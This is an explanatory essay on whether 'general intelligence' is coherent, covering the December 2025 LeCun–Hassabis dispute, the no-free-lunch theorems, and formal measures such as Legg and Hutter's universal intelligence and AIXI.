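# Whether General Intelligence Is a Coherent Notion, and What Human Minds Owe to Their Surroundings

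## What the dispute is about and the words it needs

General intelligence is the ability to succeed at, or to learn, a wide range of different tasks. Psychologists have used the phrase for more than a century, mostly to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it in the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Humans are the model case because a person can learn to cook, sail a boat, prove a theorem or keep accounts, a task evolution did not prepare anyone for.

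Some critics hold that no intelligence is general, not even human intelligence, or that the word applies only in a sense too weak to matter. A separate doubt is whether the breadth of human ability comes from the brain alone. A person who grew up without language, teaching, writing or tools could do few of the things just listed, so some of that breadth may come from the surroundings. Both doubts bear on whether human ability is a fair measure of generality.

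### The exchange of December 2025

The dispute is old, but two prominent AI researchers set it out briefly in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta after twelve years, was the guest on the 15 December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, *EP20* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argues that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He gives the example of chess, which he thinks people play badly because they cannot search or remember enough positions.

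LeCun had made the same claim in a talk at Columbia University while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he added that all the problems people can imagine are problems people can imagine. The remark is a tautology, but it supports an argument that humans would seem general to themselves whether or not they were, because they wouldn't notice any problems that lay wholly outside human reach.

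Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, which he linked to the no-free-lunch theorem (the result that all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems). But he argued that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematics. On chess, he focused on inventing the game rather than playing it, pointing out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering came up with chess, science and the 747.

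Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reported that Musk posted "Demis is right". In the same report, LeCun answered that the disagreement is largely about words and objected to using "general" for "human-level". He granted that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, meaning that it could carry out any computation given the right program and unlimited time and memory. But he said that in practice it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions, where a function is any rule that pairs inputs with outputs.

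It is unclear how firmly LeCun holds to that concession. Benzinga produced its article partly with AI tools and paraphrases him. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he later co-authored, calls the approximate Turing-completeness of brains "far from an obvious fact" and accepts it only for the sake of argument. Either way, his case does not depend on denying it.

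The two men agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Both think that evolution shaped the brain for an ancestral way of life, that finite minds specialise, and that the best human chess falls short of the best possible chess. Both expect that machines can reach human level, and Columbia Engineering reports that LeCun called that goal possible and desirable. After the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that both had separately said that current large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text) were not a path to human-level intelligence.

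The dispute is partly about terminology and partly about what humans can do. A commenter on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* describes a reasonable, purely terminological view close to LeCun's, on which "AGI" is a badly chosen term and "human-level AI" a better one. LeCun's own position goes further. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer Hassabis with two claims that could be wrong: humans can neither act intelligently in all computable environments nor adapt to every computable task given time and resources.

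### Task, environment, task distribution, prior

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing a machine by sending it into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. Goldfeder and colleagues mention the test because it highlights how well people adapt to places they have never seen. It also helps explain four words that the argument needs.

A task is a goal together with a way of telling whether someone has reached it. Making a drinkable cup of coffee is a task, but "being good in the kitchen" only becomes one once somebody specifies what counts as good.

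An environment is everything that the agent (the person, animal or machine doing the task) acts on and gets responses from. In Wozniak's test, the environment is the kitchen, including the stiff drawer and the unfamiliar kettle. The task is the same in every house, but the environment changes. An agent that can make coffee only at home has learned a narrower skill than one that can make it anywhere.

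A task distribution is a set of tasks with a weight on each, which fixes how much that task counts in the total. A shift in a café is an everyday case: a great many coffees and the occasional blocked sink. If the weights add up to 1, the overall score is the sum of each weight times the score on that task:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A worker who succeeds at 90% of attempts to make coffee and 10% of attempts to unblock a sink scores 0.86 if coffee has a weight of 0.95 and sinks have a weight of 0.05. The same worker scores 0.50 with equal weights and 0.14 with the original weights swapped. Much of the dispute over whether humans are general is about such weights, which people often leave unstated.

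A prior is what a learner assumes or knows before it sees any data. A visitor to an unfamiliar kitchen looks for cups in the cupboards, not under the floorboards, and usually finds them quickly because kitchens are much alike. An agent with no priors would have to search under the floorboards too. But if someone has moved everything, the visitor's assumption wastes time, so priors help to the extent that they fit the environment.

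### What people mean by "general"

At least six meanings run together in the debate.

- Success on all problems, with each possible problem counting the same. LeCun leans on this standard when he points out how few of the possible functions a brain can represent.

- Success weighted towards some problems. Universal intelligence, the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, covers all computable environments and counts the simpler ones for more. OpenAI weights very differently in its charter, where the aim is to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

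- The ability to learn anything in principle, with no limit on time, memory or data. Hassabis relied on this meaning in his reply.

- A common factor in test scores. Psychologists call it the g factor: the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. It concerns differences between people. If everyone had identical scores there would be no correlations to account for and hence no g factor, however many things each person could do.

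- A broad mental faculty, meaning some capacity, or a small set of them, that does the work in many fields at once. Such a faculty might explain why humans surpass chimpanzees at both shipbuilding and algebra. This is a hypothesis about causes, so success on many tasks is evidence for the faculty but could also come from many separate skills.

- The range of things humans do. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, define AGI by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

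A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A machine that had every skill of an educated adult but could never learn a new one would cover the human range and fail any standard that requires learning. An untrained learner with unlimited memory could in principle learn whatever is computable, but before training it could not do even a simple task such as tying a shoelace.

Both sides of the December exchange used more than one meaning of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues quote an earlier definition from Hassabis based on the human range, on which AGI should do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". His defence against LeCun instead used learnability in principle, and neither meaning implies the other. LeCun measures against what machines can do on one problem when he complains about chess, and against every possible problem, of which chess is a tiny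 part, when he complains about the space of all functions.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes, giving eight combinations. The first axis separates systems that can already do tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues also see the first split in the usual reasons for calling humans general. Some people point to the many things an average educated adult can already do, and others to a human's ability to specialise in medicine, plumbing or mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both groups define generality in human terms and then hold up humanity as the perfect example of it.

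### Contradictory, empty or trivial

"There is no such thing as general intelligence" can express three different objections, and answering one may not answer the others.

One objection to general intelligence is that the notion contradicts itself. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be internally consistent, meaning that anything it classes as general must really be general. They hold that every definition limited to a subset of tasks fails this test, and they apply the same reasoning to the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet measures intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to its priors and experience. He grants that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

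"General intelligence" is a contradiction only if "general" means "without any limit". The word is ordinarily used more loosely. A general practitioner treats a wide range of complaints and sends the rest to specialists, and nobody thinks the job title is incoherent. The authors anticipate the objection that they are arguing over semantics and reply that a field should name its goal carefully, because the wrong name hides how to reach the goal and can narrow it to copying humans. These reasons support choosing another term, as the authors go on to do, but do not show that "able to learn a wide range of tasks" contradicts itself.

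A more serious complaint is that the notion is coherent but empty, meaning that we can say clearly what general intelligence would be, but nothing has it. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as a problem of feasibility. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and also argue from limited resources. Suppose a system divides finite energy E evenly among n tasks. Each task gets E/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on them. They conclude that no finite system can be strong at every computable task, and that Legg and Hutter's definition fails for that reason.

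The arithmetic is right, but it treats what each task requires as separate. Someone who has learned to read does not have to learn again for each new book, and if tasks share enough of their parts, adding one more may require little extra. The division leaves out how much real tasks share, which is a factual question. A scale can also work when nobody reaches the top of it. Agents can score higher or lower on Legg and Hutter's measure, so they could still be compared even if the maximum for real agents were low.

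The third complaint is triviality, which seems the hardest to answer. Something does satisfy the notion, but only because the standard is wrong. If "general" means "covers what humans cover", then humans are general by definition, and we learn nothing about them by saying so. Learnability in principle raises a similar worry, since an old home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program. Goldfeder and colleagues come closest to this complaint when they write that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". LeCun's remarks on the podcast combine all three complaints: the concept makes no sense, no such thing exists, and the word is just another name for the human level.

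### What a non-trivial sense would need

A useful sense of "general" must describe a property that some systems have more fully than others and that predicts success on tasks new to the system.

We can use the term "general intelligence" to tell things apart only if it allows for differences of degree. If nothing meets the standard, or everything does, a person, a crow and a pocket calculator all fall in the same class. We can separate them by how many kinds of task each can learn, or how fast each learns them.

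Prediction matters because a long list of achievements might not reflect any ability that carries over to new tasks. Suppose a firm tries many temporary workers on twenty different jobs and then on ten new ones. If the workers who did well on the twenty also tend to do well on the ten, their record reflects something that carries over. If results on the first jobs don't predict results on the new ones, each worker has a set of separate skills, and calling that set "general" means only that it is large. The same trial works for animals and machines, provided the new tasks are really new, because a system that has already seen the answers will pass without having anything that carries over.

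A sense of this kind is always relative to a task distribution. If the ten new jobs are drawn from ordinary office and warehouse work, for example, doing them well does not show that the worker could echolocate. Hassabis can accept this without changing his position, since he already allows that finite systems specialise around what they learn from. LeCun should not object much either. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue adaptability, which they describe as the time a system takes to learn a new task together with the range of tasks it can learn. Since both quantities come in degrees and concern future tasks, adaptability is a non-trivial sense of general intelligence under another name.

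The authors would answer that human adaptability is itself specialised, because people adapt very well but only within the range of tasks that evolution equipped them for. The core of the dispute is therefore a factual question that a definition cannot settle: how far human learning extends beyond the problems that shaped it.

We also need to specify what is being scored. Hassabis credits "our brains" with the 747, but no single brain could have designed and built one. It took thousands of people, using mathematics and metallurgy that earlier generations had worked out and written down. If the firm in the example gives its temporary workers manuals, calculators and experienced colleagues, their results on the ten new jobs measure the workers together with that support.

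## The no-free-lunch argument against success on every possible problem

No learner can be generally intelligent if every possible problem counts equally. David Wolpert published a proof of this for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a companion result for search in 1997. Both results are called no-free-lunch theorems. Chollet has cited the theorem to argue that there is no general intelligence, and LeCun has argued the same by counting functions. Their mathematics is sound, but both arguments depend on giving every function equal weight.

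### The theorems, and a case small enough to check

The 1996 theorem concerns learning from examples. A learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and must guess the labels of the remaining inputs. If we average its success evenly over every possible function from inputs to labels, every learner gets the same result, which is 50% when there are two labels.

The argument can be proved for a small case with four inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each labeled 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible functions. A learner sees the labels of 00, 01 and 10 and has to guess the label of 11. Exactly two of the 16 functions fit any three labels it sees, and those two differ only on 11. For example, if the three labels are 0, 0, 0, the full list is either 0, 0, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 0, 1. Any guess is right for one function in the pair and wrong for the other. There are eight possible sets of three labels,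 and so eight such pairs, which means every deterministic learner is right on 8 of the 16 functions. A learner that guesses at random also averages one half, because if it guesses 0 with probability p, it is right with probability p on one function in a pair and 1 − p on the other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with a slightly stronger result. Someone guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Each method is right every day in one history, wrong every day in another, wrong on one day in three histories, and wrong on two days in the remaining three. The methods therefore have the same distribution of results, as well as the same average, so no method can do well in most histories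 by doing very badly in a few.

The result requires that the average weights all possible problems equally and that only unseen inputs count. If we also tested the learner in the four-input example on the three labels it had already seen, a learner that remembered them would average 87.5%, and a coin toss would average 50%.

The 1997 theorem concerns search, such as looking for the lowest point in a landscape by measuring the height at one place after another. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a method that heads downhill with one that heads uphill. Averaged over all possible landscapes, the two methods are equally good at finding low points, provided we ignore repeat visits to the same place. In most of these landscapes, the height at one place gives no clue to the height at neighboring places.

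### From the theorem to "no such thing"

Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's argument runs as follows, with one premise that he leaves unstated:

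1. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can "outperform random chance across all possible problems".
2. Intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm. (Chollet puts this as an "if".)
3. A general intelligence would have to outperform chance across all possible problems. (This is the unstated premise.)
4. So "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence".

Chollet also infers that we can only understand intelligence "with respect to a specific problem". He adds, from observation, that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised: Go programs in playing Go, octopuses in being octopuses, and humans in being human.

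The first premise is true if "across" means an even average over unseen cases, though Chollet does not mention the weighting. The second is harmless here. The argument fails at the third, because hardly anyone who calls human intelligence general means that people would beat chance on problems drawn evenly from all possible functions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

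The theorem does not support the point about octopuses either. It holds for every learner, so a human, an octopus and a coin toss all get the same score. The claim that humans are specialised in being human needs evidence about humans. The theorem also does not imply that we must understand intelligence relative to one specific problem. We could equally choose a class of problems, and Yudkowsky thinks the class humans can handle is potentially very broad.

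### Counting the functions a brain could compute

LeCun's argument is about what a brain can represent, whether learned or not. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he offered what he called a "quasi mathematical demonstration". About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each is either on or off at a given moment, the brain receives a million binary inputs, and recognising a pattern means computing a yes-or-no function of those inputs.

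Two binary inputs give 4 input patterns and 2^4 = 16 functions. Three give 8 patterns and 256 functions, and ten give 1,024 patterns and roughly 10^308 functions. A million inputs give 2^(1,000,000) patterns, a number with about 301,000 digits, and 2^(2^(1,000,000)) functions. (The transcript in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun* is missing an exponent, so it gives the number of patterns as the number of functions.) LeCun concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny" fraction of these functions, and that humans are therefore "ridiculously specialized".

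He did not estimate this fraction in that interview, but we can calculate a generous upper limit. Suppose a complete description of a brain's connections takes 10^18 bits. Then at most 2^(10^18) different brains are possible, and together they can compute at most that many functions of the inputs. The exponent in that total, 10^18, has 19 digits. The exponent in the total number of possible functions, 2^(1,000,000), has about 301,000 digits, so the fraction that brains can compute is practically zero.

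But any other physical system does just as badly. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would still compute a share of the possible functions too small to write out. Giving people notebooks and computers does not help, for the same reason. The count therefore can't distinguish a person from a crow, or from the superhuman specialists that Goldfeder and colleagues would like the field to build. They nevertheless repeat the argument when they write that people can represent an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

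Nearly all the missing functions also lack any pattern. There are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so the shortest description of almost every function is about as long as a table with one row for each of the 2^(1,000,000) inputs. Nobody could write such a table down, let alone set it as a task. LeCun made a similar remark in the interview, that every whole number is random except the ones you can actually write down. The comparison weakens his argument if the tasks that matter are ones somebody could state.

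LeCun answers that we would not notice what we are missing. He compares our situation to what physicists know about a gas. They can measure its pressure and temperature, which are a tiny part of the information about where every molecule is and how it moves. The molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that people are not wired to perceive. This is possible, but the size of the space of functions is not evidence for it. Evidence would have to be a structured problem that people cannot learn.

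In the same interview, LeCun imagines a device that cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a fixed random order. The brain still receives the whole image, but neighbouring points now arrive far apart. LeCun is sure that the visual cortex could not learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because its neurons connect mostly to others nearby. This is a far better argument than the count. Twenty bits can specify where one fibre goes, so about 20 million bits describe the whole device, which makes the scrambled task very simple by the standards of the full space. The example shows that the prior that neighbouring points belong together, which fits the ordinary world, can be useless in another world with just as much structure.

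LeCun reports no experiment, and his claim is about the visual cortex rather than the whole person. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so someone who recorded and studied the scrambled signals might work out which fibres used to be neighbours. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body. He doubts that the brain's movement areas limit what a person could learn to control, since people given a console and an octopus-like robot could use everything else they know to learn to operate the robot.

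### Three ways to predict a coin

Aaronson and Yudkowsky's main reply to the no-free-lunch argument is that the real world is not drawn evenly from all possible problems. Yudkowsky illustrates this in the MIRI reply with a series of flips of a coin that may not be fair.

The simplest learner always gives heads a probability of 0.73, so it never learns anything. It still does as well as possible if the coin lands heads 73% of the time.

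Another learner uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails.

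Laplace's rule uses only the number of heads and tails, not their order. If sixteen flips alternate, starting with heads, it still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next flip, while a person would be fairly sure of heads. A third learner can also detect this pattern. One simple version starts with half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on strict alternation, with either side equally likely to come first, and shifts weight towards whichever predicts better. After sixteen alternating flips, it gives heads a probability of more than 99.99%.

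To compare the three, charge a learner −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. A forecast of 50% costs 1 bit whatever happens, and a confident forecast costs almost nothing if it is right and a great deal if it is wrong. Over a long run, the average costs per flip are these:

| Coin | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule plus alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
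| 73% heads | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 7% heads | 1.79 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Strict alternation | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fair coin | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Laplace's rule does at least as well as the fixed guess on every coin in the table, and the learner that also spots alternation does at least as well as Laplace's rule. Yudkowsky orders learners from less to more general in this sense. He ranks people higher still, because they would also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule only settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads. He ranks Solomonoff induction above people. It is an ideal method that can learn any sequence a short program could generate, but no computer can run it in full.

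Here the extra breadth makes predictions only slightly worse. On the coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed guess has a total log loss of about 168 bits over the first 200 flips, and Laplace's rule has about 171. Adding alternation never adds more than 1 bit to the total, however long the sequence, because the learner always assigns the whole sequence at least half the probability that Laplace's rule would.

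The bottom row still shows the no-free-lunch result. A fair coin is equally likely to produce every sequence of a given length, so no learner can average less than 1 bit per flip on it. If we counted only right and wrong guesses, all learners would tie, but this scoring also penalizes misplaced confidence, so their averages can differ. The learner that spots alternation gains many bits on the two alternating sequences and loses up to 1 bit on each of a vast number of others, so it loses on average if all sequences count equally. But a learner that assigned equal probability to all sequences would still give heads a 50% chance on the next flip after seeing a thousand heads in a row.

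Evolution is said to have filled human brains with assumptions, but built-in assumptions make a learner narrow only if experience cannot correct them. Suppose a learner predicting the coin uses Laplace's rule but begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first forecast is 73/100, the same as the fixed guess. If the coin then lands heads only 70 times in 1,000 flips, the learner's forecast drops to 143/1,100, or 0.13, while the fixed guess stays at 0.73. Yudkowsky considers it an open empirical question whether the human brain's movement areas are more like this learner or the fixed guess.

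### An uneven world is not enough

The reply is right that the world is not an even draw, but Wolpert warns that this alone does not favour any learner over another. With the four inputs, suppose a matching learner guesses that 11 has the same label as 10, and a contrary learner guesses the opposite. If the two labels agree 90% of the time, the matching learner scores 90% and the contrary learner 10%. If they disagree 90% of the time, the scores swap. If 00 is always labelled 0 but all labelings of the other three inputs are equally likely, both learners score 50%, even though half the functions never occur.

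All three worlds are uneven, but a learner benefits only if the extra weight falls on functions on which it does well. Wolpert expresses this as an inner product, the sum of the learner's score on each function times that function's probability. The overall score for a shift in a café is calculated the same way.

Wolpert also argues that scientists have not stated exactly which kind of unevenness they rely on. In cross-validation, researchers hold back some of their data, test several methods on it and choose the one that does best, whereas in anti-cross-validation they choose the one that does worst. Averaged over all functions, the two do equally well. No scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but Wolpert says that nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that would justify preferring cross-validation. Reasoning about probability distributions over functions does not remove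 the problem, because a similar theorem shows that a learner that beats another on one set of distributions does correspondingly worse on the rest.

The theorem bears on David Hume's problem of induction, the problem of how past experience can justify beliefs about what we have not yet observed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that every procedure that works from data alone must have some bias, but they reject the conclusion that all learning methods are equally unjustified. Wolpert does not claim that all functions are equally likely in the real world, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that there is no reason to assume it. In their view, giving all functions equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the example with four inputs, equal weights mean that the three known labels carry no information about the fourth.

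They suggest judging many standard methods relative to a model, the set of functions that the user considers possible. For example, suppose the user of the matching learner expects the label to depend only on the first digit. Four of the 16 functions fit that model, and the learner is right on all four. It is right on only four of the other twelve, so the total is still 8 out of 16. If the model is correct, the user has a guarantee without having to prove that the world is suited to learning in general. One method can also serve many fields with a different model in each, although somebody still has to choose the models.

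So generality is relative to a kind of world, and Yudkowsky accepts this. He points out that people can function on the Moon because induction still works there, and that they would fail in a universe where the future had no compact relation to the past. Accepting this means giving up "general" in the sense of "without any limit", but it matters much less when we compare a person with an octopus, because both live in the same universe.

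But there are many kinds of structured world, and one learner may outperform another in some of them and do worse in others. The scrambled optic nerve is one example, and a world in which every alternating run broke off after a thousand flips would be another. The theorems rule out a learner with no prior that beats chance on unseen cases in every possible world. They do not rule out a learner that succeeds on every problem in a very large structured class, and we cannot infer from them how large a class humans cover.

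### How much structure real problems have

Researchers can at least check whether real problems look as if they were drawn evenly from all possible problems. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint discuss a sharper version of the theorem for search. If all the functions in a finite set are equally likely, every search method does equally well on that set if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among its inputs always gives a function in the set. A set of smooth hills is not closed under permutation, because shuffling the heights of a smooth hill usually makes it jagged.

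Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. The 16 two-valued functions on four inputs form 65,535 non-empty sets, and only 31 of those are closed. Igel and Toussaint report that such sets become a negligible share of the total and that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be among them. Exact ties between search methods should therefore be unusual, although this result does not show which method will do better.

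Compression is a useful test of whether data has a pattern to learn. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and for data with a pattern, that program is much shorter than the data. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, so a string drawn uniformly at random is almost never compressible. Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), found that real datasets are highly compressible.

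The method uses the link between learning and compression. Suppose a program predicts a million yes-or-no labels and is right 99% of the time. We can store the program and a list of its mistakes instead of the labels, and the list takes only about 81,000 bits. If the program is short, the labels were compressible. A model that predicts well therefore gives an upper limit on the complexity of its data.

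Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT models, a family of neural networks for text, are biased toward simple sequences even before training, when their settings are random. This bias is a loose prior that is not tied to any particular subject. If most real problems have fairly simple structure, one such prior could suit many of them, which may partly explain why similar networks can learn such different kinds of data.

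Wolpert had already objected that earlier attempts to refute the theorem in terms of program length merely assume a particular prior. This objection holds against any claim that simplicity must work in every world, but it has less force against Goldblum and colleagues, who looked at actual datasets and found that the assumption fit them. Extending that finding to future data requires one more step of induction, which even Wolpert's scientists take whenever they use cross-validation.

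### What breadth costs

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem more modestly, to support their case for specialists. They describe it as the result that no single method "works best for every problem". But a generalist does not need to be best at everything, so we should judge it by how far it falls behind the specialist. Laplace's rule loses to the fixed guess on one particular coin, by about 3 bits in 171, and wins easily on most others.

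*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, dismisses the theorems as uninteresting because we only need intelligences that do well in most environments. That is too quick if "most" counts every environment equally, since in the oatmeal example every method beats chance in exactly half the histories. But the post treats performance on the problems we care about as the real question, and raises the possibility of a stronger theorem under which generalists would be hopelessly weak compared with specialists even on those problems.

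A toy model in the post shows how that could happen. It scores social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the scores to get a system's power. A balanced system scoring 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000. One scoring 20, 20 and 5 has 2,000, and a specialist scoring 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If all three systems are equally hard to build, the specialist is the best choice, even though balanced scores give a larger product for the same total. However, the scores are invented, and the coin learners show that breadth can also come with almost no sacrifice.

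The post also argues that people are poor general intelligences because they would be hopeless at predicting a random complicated Turing machine. One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that. The commenter also pointed out that people have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, including chemical engineering and programming, although evolution never produced a specialist in either. This suggests that building a general learner and letting it specialise can work better than building each specialist separately. The post's author agreed that humans have been extremely successful, but replied that societies took a long time to become so powerful, with each generation building on what earlier ones had learned.

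## Formal measures of generality and the weighting each must choose

If all learners score the same when every possible problem counts equally, a measure of generality can distinguish them only by giving some problems more weight than others. Researchers have weighted problems in at least three ways: by how simple the environment is, by how well the task suits the knowledge people are born with, and by how difficult the task is. A computer that plays only chess looks narrow under any of these weightings, but how general humans are is much less clear.

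### Simplicity and prediction

An IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter (2007) use this example in *Universal Intelligence* to point out that intelligence tests already reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

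Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, gives "simplest" an exact meaning. But the length depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. For any two reference machines, the complexities differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data, because each machine can run a fixed-length translator for the other's programs.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, uses program length to make predictions. It considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a given next symbol is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that output it. Infinitely many programs fit any data, but suppose for simplicity that only two fit the data 0101, a 5-bit program that alternates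 for ever and a 9-bit program that prints 0101 and then only ones. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the next symbol is 0 with a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. If a 1 appears instead, the alternating program is ruled out.

The choice of reference machine does limited harm to prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that when a deterministic program generates a sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore changes this limit only by a constant.

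### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure for agents that act as well as predict. They started from an informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
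- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, again given everything so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on the chosen reference machine.
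- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.

Goals enter the formula through the rewards. An environment that rewards winning at chess is different from one that rewards losing, even if the board and the opponent are the same.

In a toy case with three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A collects the full reward in the 1-bit environment and nothing elsewhere, so its weighted sum is 0.5. Agent B collects nothing in the 1-bit environment and the full reward in the other two, so its sum is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. A ranks higher than B, although it succeeds in fewer environments.

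Legg and Hutter apply the formula to a series of simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low. It can only play chess, which has a small weight because its rules take a long program to describe. A very basic learner scores higher because it picks up simple regularities in many environments. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, chooses that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

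The basic learner still misses a lot. In one of their examples, the environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, and a learner that doesn't remember its last action cannot discover this. In another, set on a playground slide, resting at the bottom yields a small reward each cycle, while climbing yields nothing but leads to a much larger reward on the way down. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. Agents with more memory and foresight handle these cases and so rank higher, as one would hope.

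AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest on the scale. It weights every computable environment it might be in by simplicity, as Solomonoff induction does with sequences, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. They expect humans to exploit very simple environments well, but much of the brain is set up to process information from human senses, and they think some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

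The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to this measure, because the weights are uneven. Legg and Hutter allowed that a similar theorem might still put a ceiling on agents a computer can run, which is roughly what Goldfeder and colleagues assert about finite systems. Leike and Hutter prove a result that counts against such a ceiling, using a slightly different version of the measure. No agent can score a full 1, since some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. But for any margin, however small, some computer program scores within that margin of AIXI. The program only has to store AIXI's moves for a large enough number of steps, because later rewards count for very little. Such agents remain infeasible because of the resources they would need, not because they are finite. The table of moves would be impossibly large, and nobody could work out what to put in it.

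### Rigging the reference machine

In the toy case, suppose we switch to a reference machine that reverses the complexities. The environment that took 1 bit to describe now takes 3, and the one that took 3 bits now takes 1. Although neither agent has changed, agent A's score drops to 0.125 and agent B's rises to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so B now ranks far above A.

No complexity changed by more than 2 bits, which would hardly matter to a predictor that makes thousands of guesses. But complexity is in the exponent of the weight, so 2 bits change a weight by a factor of 4, and 100 bits would change it by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the choice was limited to simple machines.

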